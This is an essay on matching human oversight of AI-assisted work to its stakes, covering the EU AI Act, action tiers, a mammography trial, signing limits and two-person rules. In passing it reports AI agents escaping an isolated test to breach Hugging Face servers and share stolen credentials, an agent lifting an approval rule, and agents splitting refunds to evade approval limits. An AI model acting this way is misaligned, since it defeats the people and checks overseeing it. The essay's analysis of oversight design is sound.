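Most organisations judge the stakes of work by its category, by features of the particular action, or by a prediction. During its 90-day reset, Amazon gave extra checks to code in listed systems. Vercel uses a model to assess what each change does, and Meta calculates a score from past incidents. With any of these methods, organisations must set the amount of oversight before anyone knows whether the work contains an error, and often before a person has read it.

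### Lists of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act judges stakes mainly by category of use. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the Act's high-risk uses. An AI system that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk whether a trainee recruiter or the head of personnel uses it.

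A list like this is easy to apply but coarse. A program that puts CVs into a standard format is part of hiring but can't do much harm. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A system that profiles people can't qualify for this exemption.

Article 14 of the Act requires systems that remain high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't mention rank.

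Article 14 adds a second review for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

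None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 14 and 26. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

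The Act's bans on certain practices do apply, as do its rules for general-purpose AI models and most of its transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI, though Cooley says the substance of that duty remains.

Even when the high-risk duties take effect, classifying a system as high-risk won't identify which of its actions an organisation should check. A hiring agent might send a hundred harmless calendar invitations before it rejects a candidate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work afterwards may not be enough when the agent can take irreversible actions. A person then needs a chance to step in first, for instance through a confirmation prompt.

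### What the action does

In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) proposes rating each action of an AI agent by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo. Bahidika uses "stakes" only for the amount of harm and treats reversibility separately.

| Tier | Kind of action | Oversight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little harm, easy to undo | A log and periodic audits | Reading code, looking up an order |
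| 2 | Moderate harm | A person gets a notice and can revoke the action | Paying a scheduled bill, submitting code for review |
| 3 | Serious harm, or hard to undo | A person approves it first | Merging code into the main branch, issuing a refund |
| 4 | Catastrophic or irreversible | Forbidden, or several people authorise it | Making a clinical decision, changing the agent's own oversight settings |

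The last example would have covered the Bashi agent that lifted the approval rule. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses a finer scale of twelve classes and also ranks changes to approval rules near the top. It points out that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data can change this comparison.

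Reversibility is harder to judge than it sounds. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, covers both whether the data can be restored and whether the real-world consequences can be undone. The online shop can refund a double charge in minutes, but the refund won't undo a customer's bounced rent payment. *AURA-Eval* also separates the number of people, files or services an action directly affects from how much else relies on them. A change to the shop's logging tool might alter one file and still stop every payment.

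Bahidika tested the tiers on 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful or nearly harmful events involving AI. Agreement among the database's three annotators on the tier ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent, but the annotators already knew the outcomes, and people rating work in advance would probably agree less. A collection of incidents also can't show how often the tiers would send harmless work to a reviewer.

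*Can You Undo It?* (Sufi, 2026) offers some evidence about ratings made in advance. The study drafted reversibility ratings, on a five-class scale, for tools that AI agents use, and a reviewer then reconsidered 148 of those ratings. The reviewer kept 75, moved 67 up the scale and moved six down, which raised the number in the top class from 34 to 65. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could reverse an action and whether to allow for a possible failure.

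This is weak evidence about which ratings were right, because the reviewer was a coauthor of the study and, for 139 of the tools, approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches. But it shows that judgments about whether something can be undone can differ greatly within one project, depending on assumptions that are not recorded in a one-word rating.

### A score for every mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms needed only one reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

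Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed.

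| Result | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 29% more cancers were detected in the AI-supported group, while radiologists did 44% less reading. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. If every mammogram in the standard group was read exactly twice, a 44% cut means only about one in eight in the AI group got a second reader.

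The university also announced "fewer missed cancer cases", a stronger claim than the statistics support. The interval cancer rate in the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that it wasn't more than 20% higher, and they did. That is still a good result for a method that removed so many second readings.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the tiering, because the software's marks may have helped the radiologists find cancers. It also doesn't support dropping human review altogether, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

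The score measures how likely a mammogram is to show cancer, not how much harm a mistake would do. That matters less in screening than elsewhere, because missing a cancer is serious for almost any patient. When mistakes would do similar harm, it makes sense to give the second reader the cases most likely to go wrong.

Meta's risk score has the same limitation in a setting where losses vary much more. Suppose the online shop sent work to a reviewer only if a model gave it at least a 2% chance of being wrong. A help page with a 5% chance of a £10 error would get a review, but a payment change with a 1% chance of a £50,000 error would not. The shop would need to multiply each score by an estimate of the loss, so it would still have to judge the stakes.

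A predictive model also needs past failures to learn from. Screening programmes find cancers every week, but a company's worst possible failure may never have happened. A model trained on the company's ordinary incidents may be little help in predicting it.

### Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach

A stakes rating that is reasonable when someone makes it can be wrong a few weeks later. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, so even a successful attack shouldn't have hurt anyone outside it.

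On June 27, a security tool warned of suspicious activity. Staff traced it to one of the tests and found that AI agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software store and using it to move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Between July 11 and 13, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They were looking for material that would help them solve the tests.

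The test was low-stakes only as long as the agents stayed where OpenAI had put them. The alert was evidence that they were finding ways around those limits, so someone needed to rate it again as a test that could reach real systems. The June decision is still easy to understand, because a hacking alert during a hacking test can look like the test working as planned.

Stopping that test might not have prevented the breach, because the agents escaped in July through a different security flaw. OpenAI arguably had a better chance to prevent it on July 5. The software store had crashed the night before, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses staff had found, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet the next day.

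Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission about a month before the June alert. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't grasp the importance of the messages. OpenAI doesn't say how senior the on-call staff were, but a more senior person who knew only about the June alert might well have made the same choice.

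Most changes in stakes are less dramatic. Someone uses an AI system to build a spreadsheet for one team's lunch budget, and a year later another department copies its formulas to work out staff expenses. The formulas are the same, but an error now affects how much everyone is paid, and nobody has a reason to revisit the original stakes rating.

### Small pieces and small harms

A threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a larger sum to avoid the report. Bahidika calls the equivalent problem with AI agents "tier laundering", in which individually low-tier actions combine into something that belongs in a higher tier.

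Suppose the shop's AI agent can issue refunds of up to £50 without approval. A customer demands £400, and the agent sends eight refunds of £50. It may simply have found that smaller refunds go through, without trying to evade the rule. The shop could prevent this by limiting the total each customer can receive in a week without approval. Bashi's rule did much the same by requiring approval for the combined change after an agent had merged its parts.

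This works only if the organisation knows which actions belong together. During the OpenAI tests, one agent found access credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in separate tests could use them. A limit applied to each agent separately would not have counted their actions as one attack.

Small harms can also add up when nobody has split a decision into smaller ones. Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used an automated calculation to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. That was a serious sum for many of them, but an official rating a single claim might have put it in a middle tier because the amount was limited and the recipient could challenge it.

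The claims shared an error because they relied on the same faulty method of averaging income. An organisation that uses one formula, prompt or template for thousands of decisions should therefore rate its stakes by the combined harm those decisions could cause. One careful review of the formula would also take far less work than reading 400,000 letters. Reviewers would still need to look at individual cases, since a formula that seems sound in general may fail for people with unusual incomes.

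### Teams that rate their own work

The people who know a project best usually rate its stakes, and a low rating often saves them time. The AI Act lets a company decide whether its own system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register exempted systems in an EU database. According to Cooley, the European Parliament and the member states rejected this, so companies will still have to register them, through a simplified procedure. Regulators will be able to see who has claimed the exemption, but a company can sell its system without their agreeing to the claim.

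The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly a self-rating can go wrong. In its safety analysis, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of a new flight-control system as "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The system later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

Boeing's engineers may have believed their rating. They rated the failure as less serious because they counted on a person to catch it. A software team makes the same mistake if it rates AI-written changes as low-stakes because "someone would notice", when the low rating means nobody will check them. Teams should rate changes by the harm an error would do if no one caught it.

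### When too much work is marked high

Raters can also rate the stakes too high. If a change rated low causes an outage, its rater may have to answer for it, while an unnecessary review takes twenty minutes of someone else's time. A cautious rater will therefore rate work high when in doubt, and the top tier will grow.

In the worked example of a team with 100 changes, reviewers caught half of the errors in the 20 high-stakes changes, which saved $25,000. If the team marked all 100 as high-stakes, the other 80 reviews would add only $1,400 at that catch rate. If the extra work lowered the rate from 50% to below about 47%, the team would save less than it did by reviewing only the 20. If hurried reviewers caught only a fifth of the errors, reviewing everything would save about $10,600.

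There are good reasons to expect such a fall. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when requests for approval are too frequent or leave too little time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses programmers' online comments, several of which predict that overloaded reviewers will skim or stop reading. One says that a team without an automated first check has to "accept that human review becomes performative". These are opinions, but they fit Anthropic's concern that users can start approving Claude Code's requests out of habit.

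*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that overseeing AI systems wears down people's skills, and recommends treating experts' attention as scarce and saving it for decisions that require their judgement. A team could set a fixed limit on the share of work in the top tier, so that raters have to compare items with one another. This limit would be dangerous in a week with an unusual amount of high-stakes work, so the team would also need a way to bring in more reviewers.

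Making delays less disruptive would also help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that an agent keep working on steps that don't depend on the action awaiting approval. The reviewer then has less reason to hurry, because holding one payment no longer stops the whole job.

### Checking the ratings

Someone outside the team has less to gain from rating the stakes low. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies similar reasoning to oversight. For claims about high-consequence systems, it gives no credit to an organisation's own measurements of how well its human reviewers perform. It also requires tests with planted errors at a realistic workload, which would show whether approval had become a formality because too many decisions were placed in the top tier.

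But an independent rater will often know less about the work, and may not realise that the payment system depends on the logging tool. A sensible compromise is to have the team state the facts, such as which systems a change affects and how long it would take to reverse, and have an outsider assign the tier. The outsider can test some of those facts, for example by asking the team to restore a backup. A team could still leave out something important. Raters will also sometimes disagree, and always using the higher rating will make the top tier grow again.

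Random samples of low-tier work can reveal raters' mistakes. The reviewer should check whether each item was in the right tier as well as whether it contained an error. A payment change in the lowest tier shows that the rating rule can miss payment changes, even if the change itself has no errors. The sample has to be random because a risk-weighted one like Anthropic's mostly selects work already rated as risky.

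Sampling finds common misratings more easily than rare ones. If 5% of low-tier items are in the wrong tier, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one item in 1,000 is in the wrong tier, the company would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The review also comes too late to prevent any irreversible harm the work has already done.

Ratings need updating when circumstances change. A company could give each rating an expiry date and require a new one whenever the work gets new users, a new purpose or access to more data. That rule would probably have triggered a new rating for the lunch-budget spreadsheet, but only if the department that copied it had told someone.

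OpenAI is writing rules for its own tests about which warning signs staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff knew the activity was real and let it continue. Under the new rule, an alert like that would probably lead to a pause if the system rated it severe enough to page them.

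OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and the next failure may not show any of the signs it now monitors for. Frequent false alarms would also be a problem, because someone who has dismissed twenty alerts in a week will find it easier to dismiss the next one.

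The staff who receive an alert must also be able to act on it. *R-BED* treats a claim of human oversight as refuted if the reviewer can neither block nor reverse the action. When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing tools to let responders quickly halt all the tests affected by a problem.

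## How can rank and stakes be combined?

Ratings of stakes can be wrong, and some people err more often than others, so many organisations consider both the stakes and who or what is doing the work. Meta considers an author's job as well as the risk of a change, and Utah loosens its checks on a prescribing AI as the system's record grows, but only for low-risk drugs. Universities, the US military and AI companies combine the two factors in other ways, which could also work for a software team.

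### Limits that rise with rank

Most large organisations let senior people commit more money without asking anyone. The University of Connecticut publishes a schedule of who can sign its contracts, which includes these limits:

| Who signs | Value of the contract |
|---|---|
| Academic director | Under $50,000, for the director's own academic operations |
| Associate vice president for business services | Under $500,000 |
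| Executive vice president and chief financial officer | Any amount, but $1 million or more may need the trustees' prior approval |

An academic director can sign a $30,000 contract for lab software but has to send a $300,000 one to someone more senior. At Upper Iowa University, which is stricter, a budget officer can approve up to $5,000 alone. Anything larger needs at least two signatures, and above $100,000 even the president needs the board's approval.

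A software team could work out similar limits from the rule that a review is worth its cost when p × q × L > c. A person can then reasonably work alone until the possible loss reaches c/(p × q). At the online shop, the new engineer gets one change in twenty wrong and the head of the team gets one in a hundred wrong. If a review costs £50 and catches half of serious errors, their limits should be £2,000 and £10,000. A better record raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because nobody's error rate is zero.

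The head's limit is five times as high because she makes a fifth as many errors. At Connecticut, the associate vice president's limit is ten times the academic director's, and I doubt anyone has shown that their error rates differ tenfold.

The gap more likely reflects who is responsible for which budget. A company that copied such a schedule for AI-assisted work could give its senior staff more freedom than their accuracy justifies.

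The weak point of this design is that code changes, unlike contracts, have no price. A software team would have to estimate the possible loss from each change, and an author who wants to avoid review has a reason to guess low. Even a contract's price can be a poor guide to the possible loss. A $20,000 contract that gives a supplier access to student records could cost a university far more than $20,000. The University of Waterloo's *Signing Authority and Approval Register* (2025) lets research managers sign funding applications for up to $1 million, presumably because applying for money doesn't spend it.

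### Rules with no exemption for rank

Some work is dangerous enough that nobody should do it alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to ensure that nobody working alone can do anything wrong or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, whether through an honest mistake or sabotage. Units must identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, and both must hold certification under a programme that screens people for nuclear duties.

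The second person also has to understand the work. A 1996 U.S. Department of Defense manual, since replaced, required both people to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. By that standard, a trained sergeant would be a better second person than a general who had never seen the procedure.

Having more access can even disqualify someone. An earlier U.S. Department of Defense directive barred people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers sensitive information about weapons' vulnerabilities, from two-person teams that could get access to a weapon. The rule was probably meant to keep someone who knows how to defeat a weapon's protections from being one of the two people guarding it.

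The two-person rule applies to people who handle nuclear weapons, not to the decision to use them. A US president can order a nuclear strike, the decision with the highest stakes, without anyone else's approval.

AI companies have a similar problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who steals them can run the system without the company's safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic described a "two-party control" for any employee who needs access to its weights. The employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

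The two-party system makes it harder for a thief to reach the weights through one stolen account, but it protects less against Anthropic's own staff. The security standard behind it doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", and that category includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights, so it includes the people who use the two-party system. Two employees could collude, or an approver who sees only legitimate requests could stop reading the reasons. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as unfinished work.

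Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving these protections. It also recommends stronger controls across the industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Developers would then probably need to limit how far any employee, including the CEO, can get around the rules on internal AI use. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these industry-wide recommendations regardless of what other companies do.

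### Stakes decide whether, expertise decides who

A team can use the stakes of a change to decide whether it needs a review, and expertise to decide who reviews it. Anthropic appears to do something like this for code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and designated teams own the critical parts, presumably so that people who know the code check changes to it. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

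This design takes up senior people's time. In the earlier example of a team that makes 100 changes, suppose seniors do all the reviewing and spend an hour on each high-stakes change and ten minutes on each minor one. Reviewing all the juniors' work would take 15 hours and prevent $11,200 in losses. Reviewing every high-stakes change would take 20 hours and prevent $25,000. The stakes rule therefore prevents nearly $2,800 in additional losses for each of the five extra hours, and few seniors could do anything more valuable with that time.

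Experts should still avoid reviewing minor changes. If an expert catches 50% of errors and a less experienced reviewer catches 30%, the expert prevents on average $400 more in losses than the other reviewer would on a $100,000 change with a 2% chance of error, but only $4 more on a $1,000 change with the same chance.

The design works badly when a team has only one expert. If the director is the only person who understands the payment code, nobody else can properly review her changes to it. A less experienced colleague could still try the change with real data, which Bashi AI's engineers found useful, and ask her to explain anything that looks odd. The colleague would also learn the code by doing this, and might eventually become a second expert.

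### Fewer safeguards for verified professionals

AI companies also use credentials to decide how much their systems will help with dangerous work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, but its safeguards send many requests about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer of these restrictions.

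Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming security flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

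As the possible harm increases, Anthropic asks for stronger evidence and gives access to fewer people. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access may need at least two testers with recognised certifications, a business registration at least a year old, and proof of recent work. Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified security tester still faces the usual restrictions on biology.

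OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them, so OpenAI considers who is asking. Many defenders had also complained of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

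The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login system. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of the requests with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. Even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes its limited release to concern that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

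These programmes use credentials to prevent misuse, not honest error. A certification and a registered business are some evidence that a tester has good intentions and permission to attack a system, but not that the tester will enter the right server address. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software, by contrast, relies on licensed doctors to notice the software's mistakes.

Both AI companies still call for checks on what verified users do. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and of misalignment, in which the AI acts against its users' wishes. It strongly encourages verified users to turn on automated review of risky agent actions before those actions run, and recommends human oversight for higher-risk work. Anthropic requires in-house teams with Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in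 advance. It also keeps most participants' data to monitor for misuse. A verified professional therefore gets fewer refusals than an ordinary user but may get more oversight.

A patient attacker could still get through. The person behind the xz attack spent more than two years building a reputation, so a requirement that a business be at least a year old would not have been much of an obstacle. Honest defenders also have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, and says high demand is slowing Red Team Access decisions. Two weeks is a long time for a company that has just discovered a serious flaw.

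### The same payment change under each design

Suppose a junior engineer and a director at the online shop each submit the same forty-line payment change, written by AI. Their error rates match those of the new engineer and the head of the team, respectively, and an error would cost £50,000.

| Design | If the junior submits it | If the director submits it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that rise with rank | Needs approval, because the junior's limit is £2,000 | Needs approval, because the director's limit is £10,000 |
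| Two-person rule for payment code | Needs a second qualified person | Needs a second qualified person |
| Stakes decide whether, expertise decides who | Someone who knows the payment code reviews it | Someone else who knows the payment code reviews it, whatever their rank |
| Fewer safeguards for verified professionals | Doesn't affect whether the change needs review | Doesn't affect whether the change needs review |

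Rank would matter if an error could cost only £5,000. The junior would then need approval and the director wouldn't, which is reasonable if the shop has measured their error rates. If it has only assumed that directors make fewer mistakes, it should give the director the junior's limit until it has checked enough of her work.

The director may also be the wrong person to review the junior's change. If she last wrote payment code six years ago, a mid-level engineer who works on it every week would probably catch more mistakes.

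Verified access would matter if either of them wanted the AI to attack the payment system as a security test. A junior on an approved security team could get help that the AI would refuse to give the director. But that approval would not be evidence that the junior's forty lines were correct.

The shop could combine the first three designs. A reviewer who knows the code would check any change that could lose more than £10,000, whoever made it. A change that could lose between £2,000 and £10,000 would need a review only if the person who made it lacked a good measured record. Changes below £2,000 would not need a review, but the shop would read a random sample of all unreviewed changes to check that its limits were still right.

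### Objections from experts

Senior people may find it insulting to have their work reviewed, particularly by someone junior. A rule that covers every payment change is less insulting than one that singles people out, because it implies nothing about the director. But she has a fair complaint if the reviewer doesn't understand the code, or if she has to wait for someone to approve a corrected comment.

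Experts can also object that review wastes scarce time. They are often right about low-stakes work, and may be right about some high-stakes work too. If a reviewer would catch only one in twenty of the director's errors, a £50 review of her change would pay for itself only when an error could cost more than £100,000. For the £50,000 payment change, the shop would do better to find a more capable reviewer or try the change on a few customers first.

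The objection about emergencies is the most serious, since a delay can do more damage than a mistake. The U.S. Air Force allows people to break even the two-person rule for nuclear weapons when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, but it doesn't count war plan exercises as emergencies. Similarly, the shop could define an emergency as continuing harm to customers, which would exclude a late product launch.

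When a person wants to skip review because of an emergency, someone else should help decide whether the emergency is real. Under the University of North Texas System's *Delegation of Authority for Contracts and Agreements*, as it stood in 2019, the chancellor could sign an urgent contract that would normally need the board's approval. But the board's chairman first had to decide, in consultation with the chancellor, that the contract couldn't or shouldn't wait for the next meeting. The chancellor then had to notify the board in writing as soon as reasonably possible.

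That rule required notice but no review, and it set no fixed deadline. The shop needs both a review and a deadline. When customers are being charged twice, the engineer on duty could confirm the problem with any colleague by phone, release the fix, and have someone who knows the payment code review it by a set time.

The review deadline should probably be within hours rather than days. Suppose the fix has a 10% chance of containing a fault that loses £500 an hour until someone finds it, and a reviewer would catch half of such faults. Each hour without a review then costs the shop £25 on average. If the fix goes live at 9 p.m. on Friday, the delay costs an average of £1,500 if someone reviews it at 9 a.m. on Monday, but £250 if someone reviews it at 7 a.m. on Saturday.

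Later review can't help if the emergency fix does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of the payment records. The shop should require a second person for those actions even in an emergency, and prepare safer options in advance, such as a switch that turns off automatic retries. But sometimes there will be no safe option and no time to call anyone, and the engineer on duty will have to act alone. A project with one maintainer, like rsync, may also have no one qualified to review the fix afterwards.
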